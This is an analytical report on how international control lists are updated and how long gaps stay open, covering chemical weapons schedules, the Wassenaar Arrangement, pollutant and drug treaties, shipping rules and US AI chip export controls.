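The parties had already changed one of the Convention's annexes in 1999, to loosen the rule requiring 30 days' notice before transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals. One of these chemicals, saxitoxin, builds up in shellfish and can kill people who eat them. Laboratories need tiny amounts of it to calibrate their shellfish safety tests. Under the rule, deliveries that had once taken days could take six to eight weeks, according to the OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998). Scientists at the seminar warned that the delay put lives at risk, and suggested that transfers of less than 5 milligrams would meet urgent needs.

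The parties added a paragraph that waives the waiting period for medical and diagnostic transfers of 5 milligrams or less. It took effect on 9 March 2000, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Change to Section B of Part VI*, about a year and a half after the seminar. Saxitoxin stayed on Schedule 1, and the schedules did not change until 2020. The episode is a reason for some caution about broad lists, because controls that suit a weapon can also obstruct harmless work, and the parties then need a procedure for relaxing them.

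### What the new entries missed

The sponsors of the joint proposal tried to prevent evasion by describing whole families of chemicals. Kelle reports an estimate that these families have about 300 billion possible members, not counting some variants. Critics, including Russia, replied that many of these might not be very toxic and that two families might still be too few. The single extra agent that Russia proposed has its own entry, which covers no other chemical. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz called for the parties to widen that entry and add another Novichok family to avoid "dangerous loopholes".

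In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW confirmed this on 6 October, as Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) reported. The agent resembled those the parties had just listed but was not on any schedule. Its use was still illegal, as in the Salisbury case.

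No proposal from 2025 or 2026 to change the schedules has come to light, although allegations about unlisted poisons have continued. On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands said that laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American dart frogs, in samples from Alexei Navalny's body. Their statement, reported in PBS News' *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin* (2026), blamed Russia. Navalny had died in a Russian prison two years earlier, of natural causes according to the prison service. Schedule 1 does not list epibatidine; the only toxins it names are saxitoxin and ricin. Britain did not need a new entry to impose sanctions on two Russian research staff over the toxin in July, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*.

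### Is a broad ban harder to verify?

An inspector can identify a chemical but cannot see what its owner intends to do with it. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* makes this point about the 2026 allegations, explaining that whether a poison breaks the Convention depends on whether someone made it to kill. This is a serious objection to relying on a purpose-based prohibition alone. A list is easier for inspectors to check. Once a nerve agent is on Schedule 1, a state that runs an undeclared production facility for it is in breach, even if it says the work was for defence.

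The biological weapons treaty, the usual cautionary example, bans toxins that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectorate or system for checking compliance. In February 2026, the five governments said that Russia had broken both this treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reported the case only to the OPCW. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) attributes this choice to the Convention's investigation mechanisms. Both treaties rest on broad, purpose-based bans, so the biological treaty's weakness seems to come from its lack of an investigating organisation rather than the breadth of its ban.

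Broad wording also causes less trouble after an attack. On 12 April 2018, 39 days after the Salisbury attack, the OPCW reported that its designated laboratories had confirmed the identity of the chemical in its samples, although the chemical was not on any of the Convention's schedules.

Finding out who was responsible is harder, and a longer list of chemicals would not have helped much. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia to clarify four points about the 2020 poisoning. Russia sent a long set of documents that Kelle says did not address their concerns. The states repeated their request but did not ask for a challenge inspection, the Convention's strongest tool, which a party can request whether or not a chemical is listed. By then the obstacles were Russia's refusal to cooperate and other governments' reluctance to escalate.

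Broad list entries make verification harder. A chemist can check whether a molecule fits the description of a chemical family, but Kelle doubts that officials without that training can do so routinely. Software could help them if the parties agreed on which tools to trust.

The argument for combining a general ban with a list is that each covers a period when the other is weak. The ban applied to Novichoks from 1997, so they were illegal throughout the 826 days and only monitoring was delayed. This worked much better than the Montreal Protocol did for HFCs, which it did not limit until its parties amended it. Drafters of AI prohibitions could copy the combination of a ban and a list. However, a government can find it easier to leave a list out of date when the general ban already covers the worst conduct, which may be part of the reason nobody proposed a change before 2018.

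The OPCW can also prepare to identify unlisted chemicals without changing the schedules. Its inspectors identify samples by comparing them with a database of reference measurements. In May 2026 its validation group created three new categories for unlisted chemicals related to scheduled ones, according to the OPCW (2026). Reference measurements for these chemicals would help inspectors recognise one before the parties list it, though governments would still have no duty to declare it under the schedules.

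## What happens to the Wassenaar lists when one member blocks consensus?

If one member of the Wassenaar Arrangement objects to a change in its control lists, the lists stay as they are, because the other members cannot outvote it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the other parties could have outvoted Russia, so its objection to the Novichok entries only delayed them. Since 2022 Russia has blocked the addition of several emerging technologies to the Wassenaar lists, and the governments that wanted those controls have put them into their own laws instead.

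The Arrangement began in 1996 with 33 states and now has 42. Its members include the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Japan, India and every EU country except Cyprus, but not China. It keeps two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods, which the head of its secretariat, György Molnár, described in his *General Debate Statement* (2026) as a public good that any country may use. Members must maintain rigorous national export controls, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI. But no court or inspectorate can make a government adopt a particular list entry.

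### From proposal to law

A change begins when a member government submits a proposal. In late February 2016, for example, the Obama administration filed one on hacking tools, and SC Magazine reported that delegates would review it in April along with roughly 80 others. A government that misses this spring round will probably have to wait a year, because the plenary decides only in December.

Members then have to put the decision into national law. In the EU, the Commission does this for all 27 countries at once by delegated act. The 2024 plenary ended on 5 December, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). The European Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which brought that year's changes into EU law, on 8 September 2025, 277 days after the plenary. The regulation took effect on 15 November,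 after the two-month objection period, 345 days after the plenary.

A proposal filed in late February 2024 would therefore have become EU law nearly 21 months later. More than half of that time came after the members had agreed. The estimate excludes the time it took to notice the gap and draft an entry.

The neighbouring years look similar. The table combines the plenary dates with publication dates from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). For the latest update, the publication date comes from *Check your material master* (2026), a notice by the customs software company AEB.

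| Plenary ended | EU list published | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | 7 November 2024 | 343 |
| 5 December 2024 | 14 November 2025 | 344 |
| 4 December 2025 | 19 November 2026 | 350 |

The similar figures suggest that the Commission's annual routine determines the timing, however difficult the items are. Other members follow their own timetables. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) came out on 11 September 2020, 21 months after the plenary. In the meantime, an exporter in one member state may need a licence for a product that a competitor in another can ship without one.

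### The intrusion software entries

Consensus also makes a bad entry hard to remove or rewrite. The members found this out with their controls on hacking tools.

During the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, activists learned that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with commercial software from Western companies. Human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to the Libyan government, and others pressed Britain to restrict such exports, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Britain and France took the problem to the Arrangement, and in 2013 the members added controls on "intrusion software", which roughly means software that defeats a device's defences to extract data or change how the device runs.

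The drafters tried to leave room for legitimate research by keeping intrusion software itself off the list. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) explains, the entries covered the platforms that command and deliver such software, and the technology for developing, producing or using those platforms. They also covered the technology for developing intrusion software. In export law "technology" includes technical know-how, so a document or a conversation could need a licence.

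Security researchers objected that their own work fitted this description. They write attack code to test the systems they defend, and they send one another samples and explanations of flaws. Contributors to Just Security accepted that the experts meant well, but questioned whether an auditor's rootkit (code that hides in a machine to control it) differs from the tool she uses to install it. According to Learn Export Compliance, commenters told the US government that export rules could prevent a researcher from promptly reporting a flaw in a foreign company's software. In The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*, Katie Moussouris, a security executive who advised Washington on the reform, called the aim "noble" but said that as a result defenders could not exchange information they needed to analyse malware.

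These objections persuaded the US government to go back to the Arrangement and try to renegotiate the wording, after public comments on BIS's 20 May 2015 proposal to adopt the controls. According to the law firm Steptoe, the administration failed in 2016 but succeeded at the 2017 plenary. Grooten reported the change in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017). The new text exempted the cross-border sharing involved in disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to security incidents, according to an opinion article in The Hill. It also made clear that the controls did not cover ordinary software updates, provided they did not update intrusion software or turn a harmless program into a malicious one. Steptoe adds that many observers still had concerns.

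The original listing was quick by the Arrangement's standards, coming about two years after the height of the uprisings. The correction took another four years, even though one of the most influential members was asking for it during the last two.

The delay in national adoption did some good here. BIS asked for comments before it adopted anything, so the 2013 wording never became American law, whereas a member that had copied it promptly would have been bound by it until it was corrected. The United States adopted the revised controls in an interim final rule of October 2021. International Trade Insights (2022) reported that BIS then postponed the effective date from 19 January to 7 March 2022. By then more than eight years had passed since the original decision, a long time to leave surveillance software uncontrolled if the entries were needed.

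### What Russia blocked and what passed

The plenary met in person on 30 November and 1 December 2022, for the first time since 2019 and nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine are both members. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary from the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook, says a Russian veto has kept the Arrangement from agreeing on several additions. The European Commission, in its explanatory memorandum to the 2025 regulation, likewise attributes the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. Russia probably blocks changes because it is a target of Western export bans and has little reason to help improve the lists behind them.

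The plenary chair's annual statements list only what passed, so the best public evidence of the blocked items is what other governments later adopted. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the EU's 2025 update included items that EU states supported but that were blocked in the Arrangement. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* gives the same explanation and lists the main additions. They include quantum computers, the cooling systems and electronics that quantum devices need, advanced computing chips, and metal 3D printers. A large group covers chipmaking, including equipment for etching, lithography and depositing thin layers of material. The record doesn't show a vote or objection for each item, so it doesn't establish that Russia vetoed them all.

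Russia has let other changes through. The table draws on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) and the equivalent statements for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Plenary | Some of the changes adopted |
|---|---|
| 2022 | New controls on supersonic flight technology and on rim-driven motors for submarines; updated entries on high-performance computers |
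| 2023 | New controls on equipment for making certain electronic components |
| 2024 | New controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for producing metal alloy powders |
| 2025 | Updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites; removal of certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems |

In 2024, all 42 members agreed to control technology for producing the metal powders that advanced 3D printers use, but controls on the printers themselves had to go into separate American and European entries. The chair's statements announced "new controls" in each of the three years before 2025, but the 2025 statement announced only updates, clarifications and removals. This is weak evidence that agreement is getting harder, because an updated entry can still widen a control.

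The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026. No statement of its outcome had appeared by 5 December.

### Matching controls outside the Arrangement

Several governments responded to the veto by adding the missing items to their national lists. Hogan Lovells names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. Under EU law, each government notifies its list to the Commission, which publishes a compilation, and any other member state may then require licences for the same items. The Commission published a new compilation in the summer of 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Member states do not have to apply another country's entries, however, so an exporter could still find one that did not control the item.

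On 6 September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*, an interim final rule on quantum, chipmaking and 3D-printing items. The rule took effect that day, although exporters of quantum items to a group of partner countries had until 5 November to comply. BIS cited national security as its reason for skipping the usual proposal stage. It acknowledged that the relevant international regime did not yet control these items, and that US law required it to seek their addition to that regime's controls.

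The rule requires a licence for exports to every country. BIS presumes that it will approve applications for the partner group and refuse them for destinations it regards as security risks, including China and Russia, and it judges the rest case by case. The rule removes the licence requirement for countries that control the same items in an equivalent way. BIS calls this the exception for Implemented Export Controls, and its website has a table showing which countries qualify for which items. A government that passes matching rules gets easier trade with the United States, and no other government can veto its entry to the table.

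The EU had more difficulty, because the Commission can change the common list only to match commitments that member states have accepted in international regimes or treaties. The Wassenaar Arrangement had not added these items to its list. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control them. In its memorandum, the Commission treats those commitments as sufficient. It is debatable whether the legislature meant the condition to cover a promise among EU governments. Neither Parliament nor the Council objected, and the regulation took effect 176 days after the notification.

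The new entries are called the 500 series because their codes contain a number in the 500s, as in 3B501, which covers chipmaking equipment. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists 23 such new entries and sub-entries. They apply in all 27 EU countries, including Cyprus, which is not a member of the Arrangement.

Britain was among the countries that had introduced their own national controls on emerging technologies by the time of the EU's 2025 update, along with the Netherlands, France, Spain and Italy, according to Helder, a trade lawyer at the firm Akin. The UK government's consolidated list (2025) uses a code letter to mark entries that come from an international regime, such as W for Wassenaar, so readers can tell them apart from controls that Britain has adopted by itself.

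On 14 September 2026 the Commission announced another update to the EU control list, combining decisions taken in the international regimes in 2025 with further commitments by member states, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). It took effect on 20 November. AEB's summary lists new 500-series entries for chipmaking equipment that deposits molybdenum and ruthenium or cleans single wafers. The Commission also expanded the entry on integrated circuits.

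The time taken to close the gap is hard to measure for these items because there is no public record of when someone first exploited their absence from the lists. A rough substitute is to count from the December 2022 plenary, the first after the invasion at which Russia could have blocked them. On that count, the American rule took 645 days and the EU's took 1,080, about three times the usual wait between a plenary and EU law. Nearly 22 months of the EU's wait came after a Commission white paper called for common controls in January 2024.

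### Speed against coverage

The case for acting in smaller groups is strongest where few countries make the item. Only a handful produce the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and if all of them adopt the same control, it matters little that most of the Arrangement's members have not. More countries make metal 3D printers and electron microscopes, so a buyer has a better chance of finding a supplier in a country without the new controls. American and European rules do not oblige India, Türkiye or South Africa, all members of the Arrangement, to adopt these controls.

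Leaving an item off the Wassenaar lists also affects non-members. Molnár says the secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries, and that the lists serve as a foundation for national controls around the world. A country that copies the lists will not get controls on quantum computers from them. The United States and the EU can persuade such countries one at a time, but that loses much of the convenience of a common list.

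Differences in wording are a problem, though the governments have done more to limit them than their separate laws might suggest. The American entries use numbers in the 900s where the EU uses the 500s, and the remaining digits often match. Technology for a transistor design called gate-all-around is 3E905 in one list and 3E505 in the other, and the main quantum computing entries are 4A906 and 4A506. This strongly suggests that the drafters worked from shared texts. But the EU's 4A507, for computers containing certain advanced chips, has no counterpart in the September 2024 rule, because the United States controls such chips through separate thresholds. Hogan Lovells warns that the national lists within Europe may also differ in language, legal form and coverage. A company with plants in two countries may therefore have to classify one product twice, and can choose to export from the more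 lenient country.

SIPRI finds that governments increasingly create new controls alone or in alternative groups, yet have made no significant effort to dismantle the existing regimes. Keeping the regimes seems sensible while the plenary can still agree on submarine motors and metal powders. Separate lists also have the advantage of being easier to correct. If a 500-series entry turns out to catch harmless research, as Wassenaar's intrusion software controls did, the EU can rewrite it without Russia's agreement, although each correction may move its wording further from everyone else's.

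## Who proposes updates, and how can they bind states that did not ratify them?

Under most treaties with control lists, only a government can propose an update. Experts advise on it, and a political body, usually a conference of all the parties, makes it binding. The update can bind a state that never ratified it because the state accepted, when it joined the treaty, a procedure that counts silence as agreement or lets a majority decide.

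A regime can be strong at shaping updates but weak at making them binding, or the reverse. For example, the Wassenaar Arrangement's experts can draft an entry on quantum computers, but a single government can block it in the plenary.

### What expert panels can start

UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) lists three assessment panels under the Montreal Protocol, covering science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Governments nominate many of the experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Article 6 of the Protocol requires the parties to review their control measures at least every four years in light of the panels' reports, but it does not require them to change anything. The panels cannot propose adjustments themselves.

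The first panels reported in 1989, and in June 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely. The panels' advice on money has had less influence. In November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget for the Multilateral Fund that was little more than half the technology panel's lowest estimate.

The 25 members of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board advise on science and technology relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Director-General appoints them from governments' nominees. Their findings are not binding, and the Board has no formal role in changing the Convention's schedules. It also relies on governments for its facts, so it can do little about a weapon they prefer not to discuss. When the Board considered Novichok agents in 2011, it had no information to confirm the published claims, and no government proposed changing the schedules for another seven years.

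Experts have more power under the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living tissue and travel far from where they are used. Governments from the five UN regions nominate the 31 members of the treaty's review committee. Each member signs a declaration of interests before taking part, according to the Stockholm Convention's *POPRC Members*.

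Under the Stockholm Convention, any party may nominate a chemical. A committee then decides at each stage of a review whether the chemical goes forward, though the parties can overrule the committee if it repeatedly sets a nomination aside. The parties must take "due account" of a recommendation to list a chemical but make their own decision, according to the convention's *Overview and Mandate*. In practice they have listed all 22 pollutants the committee has recommended, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) records.

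### Eleven years for short-chain chlorinated paraffins

Short-chain chlorinated paraffins (SCCPs) are industrial chemicals with 10 to 13 carbon atoms. Manufacturers have put them in metalworking fluids, rubber belts, paints and flexible PVC. The European Union nominated them in 2006.

The POPs Review Committee first screened the nomination against four criteria: persistence, build-up in living things, long-range transport, and harm to health or the environment. It decided at its second meeting, in November 2006, that SCCPs met them. The committee then had to prepare a risk profile to judge whether the chemicals' long-range travel was likely to do enough harm to justify global action. It did not adopt one until its eleventh meeting, in October 2015.

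The third stage is a risk management evaluation, which considers the costs of control and the available alternatives. The committee adopted the evaluation for SCCPs in September 2016 and recommended listing them, as the think tank IISD (2016) reported. The parties did so at their next conference. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) attributes the long review partly to the chemicals' wide use.

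Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs), a close substitute, were already on the market. They have 14 to 17 carbon atoms, so the shortest has just one more than the longest short-chain chlorinated paraffin (SCCP). IPEN (2025), a network of campaign groups, describes MCCPs as a hazardous substitute for the chemicals listed in 2017. Britain nominated MCCPs for listing in April 2021, according to the UK government's *Risk Profile "Chlorinated paraffins with carbon chain lengths in the range C14-17"*.

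| Stage | SCCPs | MCCPs |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | 2006 | April 2021 |
| Screening criteria met | November 2006 | January 2022 |
| Risk profile adopted | October 2015 | September 2022 |
| Committee recommends listing | September 2016 | September 2024 |
| Parties agree to list | May 2017 | May 2025 |

The second review was much faster, probably because the committee had already spent a decade reviewing a closely related chemical. Even so, the parties did not list the substitute until eight years after the original, and nearly half of that time passed before any government nominated it. Neither entry covers paraffins with 18 or more carbon atoms.

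The SCCP listing was also closer to a slow phase-out than to the ban that the word "elimination" suggests. Its exemptions at first "covered nearly all current uses", according to *Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)*, a page from Euro Chlor, the European chlorine industry's association. A presentation from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, lists about eight exempted uses, from leather treatment to oil drilling, and concludes that production and releases would probably continue. Exemptions normally lapse after five years unless the parties extend them.

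### When the committee lacks facts

The parties now depart from expert advice mainly by granting exemptions. In May 2025 they listed all three chemicals the committee had recommended, but added exemptions it had rejected or never seen. They also reopened the 2023 listing of UV-328, a plastics additive, to allow its use in aircraft sealants.

IPEN complained that governments had requested many exemptions "just in case". Some committee members were more sympathetic, because companies at the end of a supply chain often do not know what their products contain. A car has about 9,000 components, and a chemical supplier may reveal nothing until a law requires it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, one member said several countries had looked into their own uses only after the committee made its recommendation.

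In autumn 2025 the committee considered brominated dioxins and furans, which form when people burn waste or recycle flame-retardant plastics. Most members thought these chemicals were similar enough to chlorinated dioxins, which are already listed, to move to the next stage. Members from China and India were not convinced that the quantities reaching remote regions caused harm there. One participant could recall only one pollutant for which anyone had proved such harm. The committee can vote, as it did on the pesticide endosulfan, but this time it deferred the decision for a year.

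The deferral will probably delay any listing by two years, because the parties meet only every two years. Their next conference is in Panama from 19 to 30 April 2027, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the 2027 Meetings of the conferences of the Parties*. It will have no new pollutant to consider, which IISD says has not happened since 2009.

In September 2026, the committee was due to screen new nominations for two flame retardants used in plastics, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2026). One of them, TBPH, is another substitute. The EU said in its nomination that companies marketed TBPH as a replacement for flame retardants the treaty already restricts, according to *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge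 & Diamond.

### Agreed facts without a decision

In spring 2025, parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed in Geneva to eliminate the pesticide chlorpyrifos, with a long list of exemptions. During the same two weeks there, largely the same governments could not agree to list it under the Rotterdam Convention, even though a listing only requires exporters to respect an importing country's informed decision on whether to accept a chemical.

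Both treaties have expert review committees, but the Stockholm parties can list a chemical by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, while a Rotterdam listing needs consensus. This may not fully explain why the two treaties treated chlorpyrifos differently. Some governments may have thought it unnecessary to list the chemical under a second treaty, and the Stockholm parties could use exemptions to win over reluctant states.

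Chrysotile asbestos is stronger evidence, because the Stockholm Convention does not cover it. Governments first proposed it for the Rotterdam list in 2006 and had not listed it by 2022, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 June 2022* (2022). The parties agree that it meets all the criteria for listing, so the experts have finished their work. In 2023 some governments proposed putting blocked chemicals in a separate annex that would bind only the states that ratified it. The proposal narrowly missed the required three-quarters majority.

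### How silence came to count as acceptance in shipping

A government can leave a treaty change unratified simply because it has more urgent work. Under the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), that inaction had the same effect as a refusal, and six sets of amendments stalled.

In 1974 governments put the stalled amendments into a new convention so that they could take effect together. They also added the tacit acceptance procedure, meant to bring later changes into force within a fixed and "acceptably short" time, according to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention*. Under this procedure, opponents of a change must collect objections to block it, and supporters no longer have to collect acceptances.

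Governments can stop a change if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The tonnage test protects the states with the largest ship registries, a handful of which could reach half by themselves. A single objector can keep itself outside the new rule, but it cannot delay the change for the others in the way that Russia delayed the Novichok entries.

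Under the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974* (1974), governments can shorten the objection period from two years to one by a two-thirds vote of those present in the safety committee. An amendment takes effect six months after the objection period ends, so the quickest route takes eighteen months. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and the code took effect on 1 July 2004.

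Tacit acceptance applies to only part of the convention. Changes to the articles, or to the general provisions in Chapter I, still need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties.

### Votes on drug schedules

The UN drug conventions let the World Health Organization (WHO) start the procedure itself, a power the other expert panels lack. Under the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs and the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances, either a government or WHO can notify the UN that a drug may need control. WHO's expert committee reviews how addictive and harmful the drug is and whether it has medical uses. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, then votes.

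The Commission can add a drug under the 1961 convention by a simple majority, but needs two-thirds of its members to add one under the 1971 convention. The decision binds all the parties, most of which have no seat on the Commission. It applies to each party as soon as that party receives notice under the 1961 convention, and takes full effect after 180 days under the 1971 convention.

WHO's advice limits what the Commission can do, but does not force it to act. Under the 1961 convention, the Commission can accept or reject WHO's recommendation but cannot replace it with one of its own. Under the 1971 convention, WHO's medical and scientific assessments are "determinative", but the Commission may also consider economic, social and legal factors.

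The Commission can also postpone a vote. In January 2019 WHO recommended removing cannabis from the strictest schedule of the 1961 convention. The Commission put off its decision until 2 December 2020, when it accepted the recommendation by 27 votes to 25.

WHO can start a review, but it may not do so early. Britain banned mephedrone, a synthetic stimulant, in April 2010, after it became popular as a legal alternative to ecstasy. WHO's experts did not recommend international control until 2014. The Commission agreed within a year, in March 2015, nearly five years after the British ban.

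National governments have tried to ban new drugs before they appear by listing whole chemical families. The British ban covered mephedrone and a large group of its relatives, but a related stimulant called naphyrone fell just outside the definition. Dealers soon sold it as a legal substitute, and the government banned it in July 2010. In February 2018 the United States temporarily banned all substances that resemble the opioid fentanyl in specified ways, and Congress made the class-wide ban permanent in 2025. The UN schedules cover some chemical variants of a listed drug, such as its salts, but they mostly name drugs one by one.

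Pollutant experts also have to choose between listing single substances and listing families. Some Stockholm Convention listings cover groups of "forever chemicals", and the committee keeps lists of examples that include substances nobody can yet make. But it is harder to find enough evidence to justify listing a wider group. The brominated dioxins and furans could include up to 4,200 variants, far more than anyone has tested, and committee members disagreed about how far results for one variant applied to another.

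### The consent objection

International law normally binds a state because the state agreed to be bound. When a change takes effect through silence or a majority vote, a state can be bound by a rule that its government opposed and its parliament never saw. Silence is also poor evidence of agreement. A small maritime administration may miss the deadline to object because nobody had time to read the text, and under tacit acceptance, that lapse counts as consent.

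The international lawyer Jutta Brunnée addresses this problem in her work on conferences of the parties, which now make much of international environmental law. The standard view is that a state's obligations come from formal acts such as ratification. In Brunnée's account, law also develops through continuing interaction among governments, and a decision's legitimacy depends partly on how governments reached it, even where formal consent is still required.

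A government that took part in the discussions and lost has a weaker objection to being bound by an update it did not ratify than one that could not afford to send a delegate. Its participation does less to answer the same objection from its national parliament, which usually has no part in those discussions.

Defenders of fast procedures usually reply that states consented in advance when they joined the treaty. Karen Scott makes a related argument in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*. She says that innovations in environmental treaties have pushed the boundaries of the law without departing significantly from the principle of consent, and she asks whether they should depart from it.

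Advance consent is most convincing when a state could foresee roughly what it was accepting. A government that joined the Montreal Protocol knew that the parties might tighten the CFC limits. A state that joined the 1971 drug convention knew that the schedules would grow, but it is harder to say that it foresaw the synthetic drugs of the 2010s.

Drafters can make advance consent more credible by limiting what the fast procedure covers. Montreal Protocol adjustments apply only to substances already listed, and tacit acceptance in SOLAS applies only to technical rules. But a narrow procedure cannot close every gap. Montreal Protocol adjustments could not cover HFCs, for example, because HFCs were not yet listed. If drafters want a wider scope, they may have to let reluctant states opt out.

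### How opt-outs reopen the gap

Under the Stockholm Convention, a party has a year after receiving notice of a new chemical listing to opt out of it. Some parties, including Canada, declared when they joined that no new listing would bind them until they accepted it. The listing of short-chain chlorinated paraffins took effect for most parties in December 2018, but for Canada only on 1 August 2022, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendements aux annexes A et C de la Convention de Stockholm* (2022). On the same day, Canada became bound by the listing of endosulfan, which the parties had adopted in 2011.

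Canada had already banned SCCPs under its own law, so the delay probably let through little extra pollution. In a country without such a law, manufacturers could have kept making and using them. A treaty's date of entry into force can therefore understate how long the gap stayed open in places where the chemical was still in use.

Some treaties limit what a state gains by opting out. Under the 1971 drug convention, a party that cannot apply all the controls on a newly listed drug must still apply a minimum set, which includes restrictions on trade. The Stockholm Convention treats a state that has not accepted a listing as a non-party for that chemical. Other parties can export the chemical to that state only if it certifies each year that it will meet certain safeguards.

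In shipping, the need to use foreign ports probably discourages objections. According to the IMO, port officials can check a foreign ship's certificates and, if they find clear signs that the ship does not match them, detain it until it is safe to sail. Shipowners therefore have good reason to meet the standards most ports expect, even one their flag state has objected to. No such check applies to a chemical made and used in the same country.

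### Do expert panels save time?

The experts' review took about ten of the eleven years between nomination and listing for short-chain chlorinated paraffins (SCCPs), and 41 of the 49 months for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs). In both cases, the parties agreed to list the chemicals at their first conference after the recommendation.

This does not show that the parties would have acted sooner without a committee. Governments nominate its members, and some of their scientific disputes are probably also about the cost of controls. Without the committee, governments might have had the same arguments at the conference, with less evidence. The parties have listed everything the committee recommended, which suggests that it settles much of the disagreement before they meet.

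Expert panels seem mainly to supply agreed facts. Those facts can speed up a decision when governments are willing to act and have a workable voting rule, as with CFCs in 1990. They have not been enough for asbestos, where one objecting government can block the listing.

A panel could save more time if it were allowed to make proposals itself. Nearly four years passed between the listing of short-chain chlorinated paraffins and the nomination of medium-chain ones, and seven months between the Salisbury attack and the first formal proposal to list Novichok agents. An expert body with WHO's power to start the procedure could have acted during those periods, though the mephedrone case shows that it might not have.

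Deadlines for expert review would also help. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council must make its recommendation within 90 days of a proposal's receipt, a period that includes the Director-General's evaluation. The Stockholm Convention sets no time limit for its committee's review, so the risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins could take nine years.

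## How quickly has the United States closed gaps in its AI chip export rules?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took just over a year to restrict the A800, a chip that Nvidia designed to fall outside the American export limits of October 2022. It took more than three and a half years to restrict the renting of AI chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries. BIS can change its rules within days because it doesn't need ratification or the votes of other governments. The press reported both gaps early, so most of the delay came from deciding what to do about them.

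### Letters and interim final rules

BIS can send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence before shipping a particular product to a particular country, and the requirement applies at once. On 26 August 2022 the US government sent Nvidia such a letter, requiring a licence to sell its two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China and Russia. The public found out five days later, because Nvidia has to disclose such news to its investors.

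A letter does not bind the recipient's competitors, who may not know it exists. To bind everyone, BIS issues an interim final rule. It put its first AI chip rule on public display on 7 October 2022, and the chip limits took effect on 21 October, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. The limits took effect 56 days after the letter to Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) told exporters at a briefing that the public had until 12 December to comment, so companies had to start complying seven weeks before the original comment deadline.

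The rule restricted chips by their performance, regardless of who in China was buying them. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that BIS took this approach because a ban on sales to the military alone would not keep chips from it. Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", the armed forces can always draw on the best commercial AI technology.

### How BIS measures a chip

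Since 2023 BIS has measured a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula counts each one as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Many chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so multiplying by the bit length gives the same TPP for both. If the results differ, the chip's TPP is the highest one.

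Manufacturers' advertised speeds usually count the multiplication and the addition separately already, so TPP is simply the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. Nvidia's specifications give these results for 16-bit operations:

- A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- H20, a later chip for the Chinese market: 148 × 16 = 2,368

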